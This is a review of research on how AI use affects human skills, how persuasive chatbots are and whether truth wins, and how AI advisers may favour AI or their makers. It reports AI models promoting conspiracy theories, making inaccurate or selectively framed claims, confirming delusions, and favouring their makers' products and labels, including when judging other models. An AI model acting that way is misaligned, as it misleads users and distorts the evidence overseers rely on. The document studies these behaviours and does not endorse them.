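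Goldman expects track records to be the best guide for laypeople deciding which experts to trust. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who can't follow the calculations. AI systems may be easier to judge this way than humans, because a tester can put the same ten thousand questions to each of them. By the 2040s there would also be two decades of AI forecasts to check.

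But companies keep replacing their models, so part of an AI adviser's track record will belong to older systems. A good record in programming also may not predict good advice on controlling superintelligence, where the right answer could become obvious only after a disaster. Track records and outside tests are still more reliable than the other three, but both need people who can set the questions and mark the answers without asking the AI. If AI use erodes those people's skills, novices lose their best means of choosing an adviser.

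### Experiments on lost practice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on skills, from three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants had to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and these participants had to solve three more problems alone. The control group worked unaided throughout.

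This experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that bar more easily with AI than without it. To fix this, the second experiment used a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. The third replaced fractions with reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

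| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

With the flaw corrected, the gap in fractions solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

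Much of the gap is probably missed practice, since the control group had just worked through about a dozen problems while many in the AI group copied answers. Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions. Some of the gap may be lower motivation, because nobody earned more for a correct answer and people used to instant answers may have seen little reason to struggle. A regulator assessing a dangerous model would have much more reason to. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts an hour or a year.

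The way people use AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who didn't use the AI solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the later gaps may partly reflect other differences between them.

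Other experiments have found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm.

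Schneider (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ways to reduce offloading, where people let the AI answer for them. A reward for using less AI help made no difference, but feedback that spelled out what offloading meant for the user roughly halved the odds of it. The feedback also raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. People may need such feedback because they don't reliably notice the problem themselves. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done.

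### Nineteen endoscopists

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. There is far less evidence that they have actually lost skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling.

In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and a standard measure of their skill is how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI to help detect growths, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the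 648 examinations they did without AI.

That is a large drop for experienced doctors, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive after getting used to a machine that pointed things out, and the researchers' own conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, is about "endoscopist behaviour".

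Patients might still be better off overall if AI helps doctors find more than they miss when working without it. Randomised trials found that AI increases detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

### Why a single survey can't show decline

Some of the most quoted evidence on AI and critical thinking comes from a survey Gerlich published in 2025. According to *Cognitive Debt*, Gerlich studied 666 people and found a correlation of −0.75 between cognitive offloading and critical thinking, and 0.72 between AI use and offloading. These correlations are strong, but the survey is cross-sectional, meaning it measured everyone only once.

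A survey could find a large gap in thinking skills between heavy AI users and everyone else even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose a town has 50 strong thinkers, who score 8 on a test, and 50 weak ones, who score 4. If 40 of the weak thinkers use AI heavily because they want the help, but only 10 of the strong ones do, the heavy users will average 4.8 and everyone else 7.2. Age could also produce a gap, since Gerlich's younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower. To show that AI weakens thinking, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they took up AI, and compare them with similar people who didn't.

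Studies that follow people over time can show whether their skills have declined only if they test those skills. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) discusses a 2026 survey by Subramanya and colleagues that questioned knowledge workers twice. Heavier AI use was associated with more dependence, and more dependence with a stronger feeling that one's skills had faded, but the survey didn't test the skills themselves. The evidence on satellite navigation is somewhat better. *Cognitive Debt* cites research in which people who had used it more over their lives had slightly worse spatial memory, and a follow-up found that heavier use was associated with a steeper decline.

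### What people do in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The study looked for signs of disempowerment, which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's values. Conversations rarely show what happened to the user afterwards, so the study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

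Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

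The study doesn't measure ordinary deference or deskilling, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately distinguish from disempowerment. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. By this definition, a million citizens could accept an accurate summary of an AI bill without thinking about it, and none would count as disempowered. The study could also miss errors that matter a great deal to a society, because another Claude model rated the conversations. Its ratings were usually close to those of human raters, but it might not detect a mistake that it shared with the model it was rating.

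### Officials and legislators

The people who write, amend and enforce AI laws need to be better at judging evidence than the average citizen, but hardly any research examines how AI affects them. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn that policymakers who use AI to gather and analyse information and draft documents may get worse at analysis and drafting. They recommend that institutions keep the ability to do the work without AI, but offer no measurements of how much ability policymakers have lost.

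Doctors are again the closest comparison. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a study of OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers clinicians' questions. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Legislators work outside their own fields most of the time, so they may have even more reason to ask an AI. The study looked at how people used OpenEvidence, not whether its answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company behind the system.

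Legislators need to be able to question a witness, notice which objection the witness avoided and find out who paid for a report, but they don't need to know how to test an AI model. They practise these skills at hearings where experts disagree. They get much less practice from a briefing in which an AI system has already turned the disagreement into a recommendation, and if they all use the same system, the whole legislature depends on a single source. Researchers could check whether these skills are declining by counting, every few years, how many planted errors legislative staff find without AI.

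### If the adviser is better than the person

But losing skill may do little harm if the adviser is more reliable than the person. Even if Onewell's residents became worse at judging for themselves, their adviser would still be right 99% of the time.

Medicine has a precedent for the worry that technology erodes skills. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to know. AI can also stimulate human skill. *Cognitive Debt* mentions the philosopher Andy Clark's example of the board game Go, where AI changed the game and human players then began to explore neglected strategies.

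Human checking can increase the number of errors. Onewell's adviser gets ten answers in a thousand wrong. A checker who corrects five of these but overrules 2% of the right answers adds about 20 errors, leaving about 25 wrong answers instead of ten.

The same checker becomes valuable if an objection prompts an investigation instead of automatically overturning the answer. Investigators then examine only 25 answers instead of a thousand, and those 25 include half of the adviser's mistakes. This helps a lot if one of those mistakes could be irreversible. Chehade's surgeons could also manage without a lost skill because they usually find out when an operation has gone wrong. A bad answer about controlling superintelligence may not become obvious in time, so somebody has to be able to find the mistake.

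How many such people does a society need? If each of k checkers independently has a probability q of noticing a failure, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each checker has a 10% chance of noticing an error, 22 checkers give a 90% chance that someone notices it, and 44 give a 99% chance. If deskilling reduces each checker's chance to 2%, reaching 90% takes 114 checkers. That is still a tiny part of a country's population, so most voters could lose the skill without much harm. This fits Dellsén's view in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is an ideal for people who serve as experts.

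But the formula assumes that the checkers are independent. If they all use the same AI tool and it hides half of all failures from them, even a million checkers will catch no more than half. Some of them must therefore be able to work without it. Other people also have to take their warnings seriously. When a checker raises an alarm and the AI answers every point fluently, legislators are in the position of Goldman's novice. A few dozen checkers therefore won't be enough unless many more people can tell a serious warning from a baseless one.

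### Skills that nobody learned

A society that depends on a few dozen skilled people has to keep training replacements. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran wrote in *The Guardian* that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may not. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese report on their article, gives their example of trainees listing possible diagnoses. Trainees used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from the embarrassment of what they had missed, but now they can get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence.

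The physician Rachael Bedard describes the same contrast in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). Bedard learned to be a doctor before AI arrived, while the students and residents are still learning. The OpenEvidence study suggests that less experienced doctors use the tool most. Relative to their share of the workforce, doctors within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users, followed by those still in training. None of this research compares the unaided skills of doctors who trained with AI to those of earlier doctors at the same stage, so it can't show that the younger ones have learned less.

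In the 2040s, senior government officials could still know how to work without AI while the staff who do most of the detailed work had never learned. A 60-year-old regulator in 2045 would have been 37 when ChatGPT came out, with years of work experience from before AI. A 35-year-old assistant who reads the bills and prepares the questions would have been 12. The officials might not notice that their staff lacked the skill as long as the AI was available.

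Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainees regularly handle cases without any AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. A similar scheme for people who check AI systems could be small. If checkers work for 30 years, maintaining a group of 44 takes about three new checkers every two years. Even if only one trainee in ten becomes good enough, about 15 trainees a year would be enough, as long as some people who can teach them are still working.

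## Persuasion by AI and whether it favours the truth

A checker who finds a flaw in an AI system still has to convince other people, and an AI may be arguing the opposite case to them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter, which covers both informing people and manipulating them. Informing people means giving them accurate evidence, including evidence against one's own case, and letting them weigh it. Manipulating them means getting around their judgment, for example by lying or frightening them. A chatbot arguing that a new model is safe could also manipulate people without lying, by truthfully describing forty tests the model passed and leaving out the one it failed.

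Collective reasoning depends most on whether AI persuasion has a truth advantage, meaning that it moves people more readily towards true claims than false ones. Suppose every resident of a town talks each month to one of two chatbots, picked at random. One argues for a true claim and the other against it. If the truthful chatbot converts 20% of the people who disagree with it and its rival converts 10%, about two-thirds of the town will eventually believe the truth. If both convert the same percentage, whether 20% or 60%, only half will. Without a truth advantage, stronger persuasion just makes people change their minds more often.

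If people can tell a chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones, AI persuasion could help societies much as discussion helped groups solve the card puzzle.

### Facts, and many of them

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them about 12 points further than a control group. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people 3.6 points more.

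Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

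But as the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model with every setting chosen for persuasion could move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with between five and six in an average conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and 16 accurate claims instead of five.

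The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive. The errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims, so developers may be able to reduce them without making the model less convincing. Listeners also don't provide much of a check on accuracy, since they are no harder to persuade when more of the claims are false.

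Quantity also explains much of AI's persuasive advantage over people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

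Voters are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,306 Americans, who knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports a shift of two to three points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the chatbot, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than ten points. A vote on an AI bill would probably be more like the ballot measure, because few people have long-held, firm views on such a bill.

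### Arguing for and against conspiracies

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Other researchers have since confirmed the reduction. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. But a trial in which the AI argues only against conspiracies can't show whether people are persuaded by the truth or by anyone who presents a lot of facts.

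Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore tested whether AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far people's belief moved, on a scale from 0 to 100.

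| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Only the model instructed to be truthful had a clear and reliable truth advantage. Without that instruction, AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and the newer models were better at both. The exception was GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table. It usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue for it, and people's belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore give AI a truth advantage, even if listeners are no more easily persuaded by true claims than by false ones.

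Telling a model to be truthful doesn't stop it from misleading people. GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories when given that instruction, partly by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. A chatbot that described only the tests a model passed would mislead people in the same way. Checking each claim in such an argument would turn up few errors.

The truth did better in some other respects. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against people's theory, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After the AI admitted that it had misled people and refuted its own false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately and from the same source, which few people who hear a false claim in everyday life can count on.

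### When people can tell the difference

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions on physics, logic and probability, which have definite answers, whereas conspiracy theories leave some room for argument about what is true. In the first of their four experiments, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, which the students had been unsure about, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer went from 51% to 47%.

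Across the experiments, true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their answer beforehand. This suggests that people need some knowledge of their own to resist a false argument, even if they couldn't have refuted it themselves. If so, persuasion and dependence would make each other worse. A society that had stopped learning about AI would lose much of its ability to tell true arguments about AI from false ones, and would be easier to persuade of either.

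Feedback made people much better at judging which model to follow. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who ask about superintelligence will rarely get such feedback.

### From nine minutes to twenty years

The scenario involves twenty years of exposure, whereas most of these conversations lasted minutes. In *The levers of political persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers who tested the debaters contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Studies of repeated conversations are still short. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, covers 770 Italians who talked to a chatbot about the same topic over four weeks.

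Suppose someone has a conversation with an AI every month, and each one moves them 10 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. If the effects simply added up, they would total 2,400 points after twenty years. That is impossible, so the effects must fade, saturate, or do both.

If they fade at a steady rate, the total effect levels off at

total = s / (1 − r)

where s is the shift from one conversation and r is the share of it that survives until the next. If 40% survives each month, the total levels off at about 17 points within a few months, and the remaining years add nothing. But at that rate only a hundredth of one per cent of an effect would be left after ten months, and the follow-up found about 14%. A steady rate that leaves 14% after ten months preserves about 82% each month, and the total would then be about 56 points. The two studies differ in their models and issues,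 so neither total is a forecast. Still, the comparison suggests that a small part of the effect fades very slowly, and over twenty years that part matters most.

Saturation means that each conversation has less effect than the one before. If each one closes a fifth of the gap between a person's view and the AI's, someone who starts at 50 and talks to an AI arguing for 100 will move 10 points the first time and 8 the second. They will be at about 95 after ten conversations, so most of the twenty years' effect will have happened in the first year. The person might also stop moving much earlier, once the AI has run out of facts they haven't heard.

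The right precautions depend on how long the effects of AI persuasion last. If they fade quickly, a decision about superintelligence depends mainly on what people hear in the few months before it, and a society could do a lot of good by protecting public debate during that time. If they persist, a slight slant that nobody noticed in 2030 could still be influencing votes in 2045.

### Small effects in ordinary use

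Ordinary conversations with AI may persuade people too little for it to matter whether that persuasion favours the truth. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) note in *Advising or Convincing?* that without deliberate steering, the effect can be too small to detect. Even deliberate persuasion may have little effect when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

The best test of this is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, it began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

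Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation with open persuasion. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Four in ten people in the hidden persuasion group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. The rest mostly got a brief aside. People in the group also noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

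The effect did not appear to grow from week to week. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as much of it as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. If a shift of 0.034 standard deviations were added every eight weeks, the total over twenty years would be 4.4 standard deviations, enough to move almost everyone to one side. Nothing in the results suggests that the effect accumulates this way, but weekly surveys over two months could easily miss a slow drift.

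This is good evidence that a company couldn't quietly turn a country against an AI bill by slipping remarks into conversations about holidays and recipes. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot for its opinion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But a legislator with a vote on the SAFE AI Act next week might well ask a chatbot about it, and that conversation would be more like the open one. Politically engaged people are usually the hardest to persuade, which should protect legislators somewhat, though perhaps less on a subject new to them.

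Views on AI risk seem easy to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. The speakers were human, and the audience had chosen to come. People who already knew the subject well moved less. Nobody can say whether the audience moved towards the truth, so researchers can measure persuasion on this question but not whether true claims persuade better than false ones.

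### Choosing whom to listen to

People can also ignore a chatbot they distrust. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning before a conversation makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

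But in that experiment, ChatGPT was trying to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most economists hold, so distrust helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move both towards conspiracy theories and away from them. Teaching everyone to distrust AI would therefore reduce both the harm from false arguments and the benefit from true ones. Distrust would favour the truth only if people directed it at the systems that mislead them, and without feedback they are bad at telling which those are. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, so two decades of use might make people more resistant to persuasion, but not necessarily better at recognising the truth.

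### Rival persuaders

The most common reason for optimism is that competing persuaders will cancel each other out. Both sides of a debate can already get a capable advocate. Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue each side of 220 contested questions, and all six argued both sides at nearly full strength. Persuasive AI needn't be expensive. In *The levers of political persuasion*, a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o after the researchers trained a second model to pick its most convincing replies.

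Persuaders that cancel each other out can still do harm, though. In the town with two chatbots, equally strong persuaders leave half the residents believing the truth, however many believed it before. That would be an improvement if only 20% had believed it, but much worse if 95% had. An even contest can make a well-established fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, seem like an open question.

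The contest may not be even, either. If one side's chatbot converts 12% of its opponents each month and the other's converts 8%, the town will end up split 60 to 40 in the first side's favour, enough for it to win most votes. Real chatbots do differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies, and Velez and colleagues cite it as showing that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

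A chatbot's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. If the chatbot arguing for the false claim is half as likely as its truthful rival to convert each opponent it talks to, but talks to three times as many people, only 40% of the town will end up believing the truth. A campaign can also buy reach without any AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and it is much easier to get people to watch a short video than to have a long political conversation.

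What people choose to share may favour the truth. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by no more than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, perhaps because they don't want to be caught spreading something false. These were mock posts, and the effect may be weaker on questions where nobody can be shown to be wrong.

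Even with equal access, the companies that build the strongest models would have an advantage, because they decide which positions their models will argue for and how hard. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then go to the suppliers of persuasive AI instead of its users.

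## Advisers with a stake: what AI systems say about AI

An adviser has a conflict of interest when the adviser, or whoever controls it, would gain from one particular answer. ChatGPT has one when a legislator asks it whether the SAFE AI Act goes too far, because the act would bind OpenAI. When a patient asks whether a rash can wait until Monday, OpenAI gains nothing from either answer, and the same is true of most questions about tax. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the advice is slanted, but it is a good reason to check.

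An AI system's advice about AI could become slanted in three ways. The system might have picked up enthusiasm for AI from its training data without anybody intending it. Its maker, or a government with power over its maker, might have shaped its answers. Or the system might have goals of its own that some answers would serve. Researchers have measured enthusiasm for AI, leniency towards the maker and refusals that look like state censorship. They have also found that models' own values affect their answers, but nobody has shown that a system slants its advice on AI policy to gain power or avoid being shut down.

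### Enthusiasm for AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, yet it appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. That could be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists.

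They therefore also compared the models' estimates with official US records. The models overestimated the pay for AI jobs by 11.0% and for closely matched jobs outside AI by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more. But the records give the standard rate for a type of job, not what each employer paid, so the models may be partly right if employers pay AI specialists above that rate. Another test avoids this problem by having the models estimate how many degrees and other qualifications college programmes awarded each year. The models overestimated AI programmes by about 28% more than similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both comparisons.

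This enthusiasm favours no particular company, and it may well reflect what people have written about AI. It could still affect policy, because a chatbot that exaggerates AI's value will probably also exaggerate how much would be lost by delaying it.

Chatbots also tend to favour whatever policy already exists. In a study published in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes and two colleagues gave six chatbots 24 policy dilemmas, describing each plan sometimes as new and sometimes as already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots supported existing plans 70% of the time and new ones 34%. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asks about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would lose 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The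 chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but it also advised against repealing the pause if it was already policy.

Some caution about change is sensible, since new policies have drawbacks, but that hardly justifies a gap this large. The dilemmas were about subjects such as biodiversity and equality, not AI, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a similar preference for inaction in moral dilemmas, so the pattern may be quite general. If it extends to AI policy, chatbots will tend to advise against passing the SAFE AI Act now and against repealing it once it is law. That would benefit AI companies while few such rules exist, even if nobody planned it.

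### The maker's reputation

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models are lenient towards the companies that made them. The researchers collected 206 news stories that each made one of seven AI companies look bad. They asked 21 models from those companies 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether to cancel a subscription or whether the company needs more regulation. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was to the company.

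Finke and Casper measured partiality as how much more favourably a company's models discuss its own controversies than one would expect from how they treat other companies and how other models treat that company. This adjusts for models that are lenient towards everyone and for controversies that are mild. A model that was always lenient towards its maker and always critical of other companies would score 1. xAI's models scored 0.15, those of the Chinese company DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. On the judges' five-point scale, the gap was about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear partiality.

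One question was whether DeepSeek needed more regulation because OpenAI had accused it of improperly harvesting data. DeepSeek's model answered no and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. That may be a good answer, but a user who sees only this reply can't tell whether it is slanted, because the slant shows up only when thousands of replies are compared.

An AI system's advice can favour its maker even when every statement in it is true. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to take the offer. Claude Fable 5 mentioned that paper in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its maker,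 compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of replies about offers from Anthropic, while the other models tested almost never mentioned one.

Claude models also gave a lower chance of the "AI bubble" bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic rather than another company. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the comparison probably exaggerates how biased Claude is relative to the other models.

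A model that is impartial about its maker's scandals can still favour its maker's products. Google's models were less impartial when users asked which AI model to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ranked their own company's products higher than the products' test results justified. The average difference was 0.2 places, equivalent to moving up one place in every five rankings.

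Such favouritism could also distort the evidence on safety, because developers use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems. Betley and colleagues had Claude pick the best of four proofs that came from the same model but were labelled as the work of different models. Claude picked the proof attributed to an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one attributed to GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent showed no such preference on the proofs, but it favoured its own company's label on another set of questions.

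Finke and Casper couldn't tell why models favour their makers. Companies might cause this bias deliberately. In 2025 xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that a change to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, had blocked sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The bias could also be accidental, for instance if a company trains its models on text by employees who think well of it. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users, but should be careful not to damage the company's reputation through its own actions. A model could easily apply the second principle too broadly.

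### Governments

China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time and one from BaiChuan 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were also false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

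Chinese training data probably explains some of this, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from it. But the Chinese models also refused more often than foreign ones when the questions were in English, and the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove regulation caused the refusals, though regulation seems the most likely explanation.

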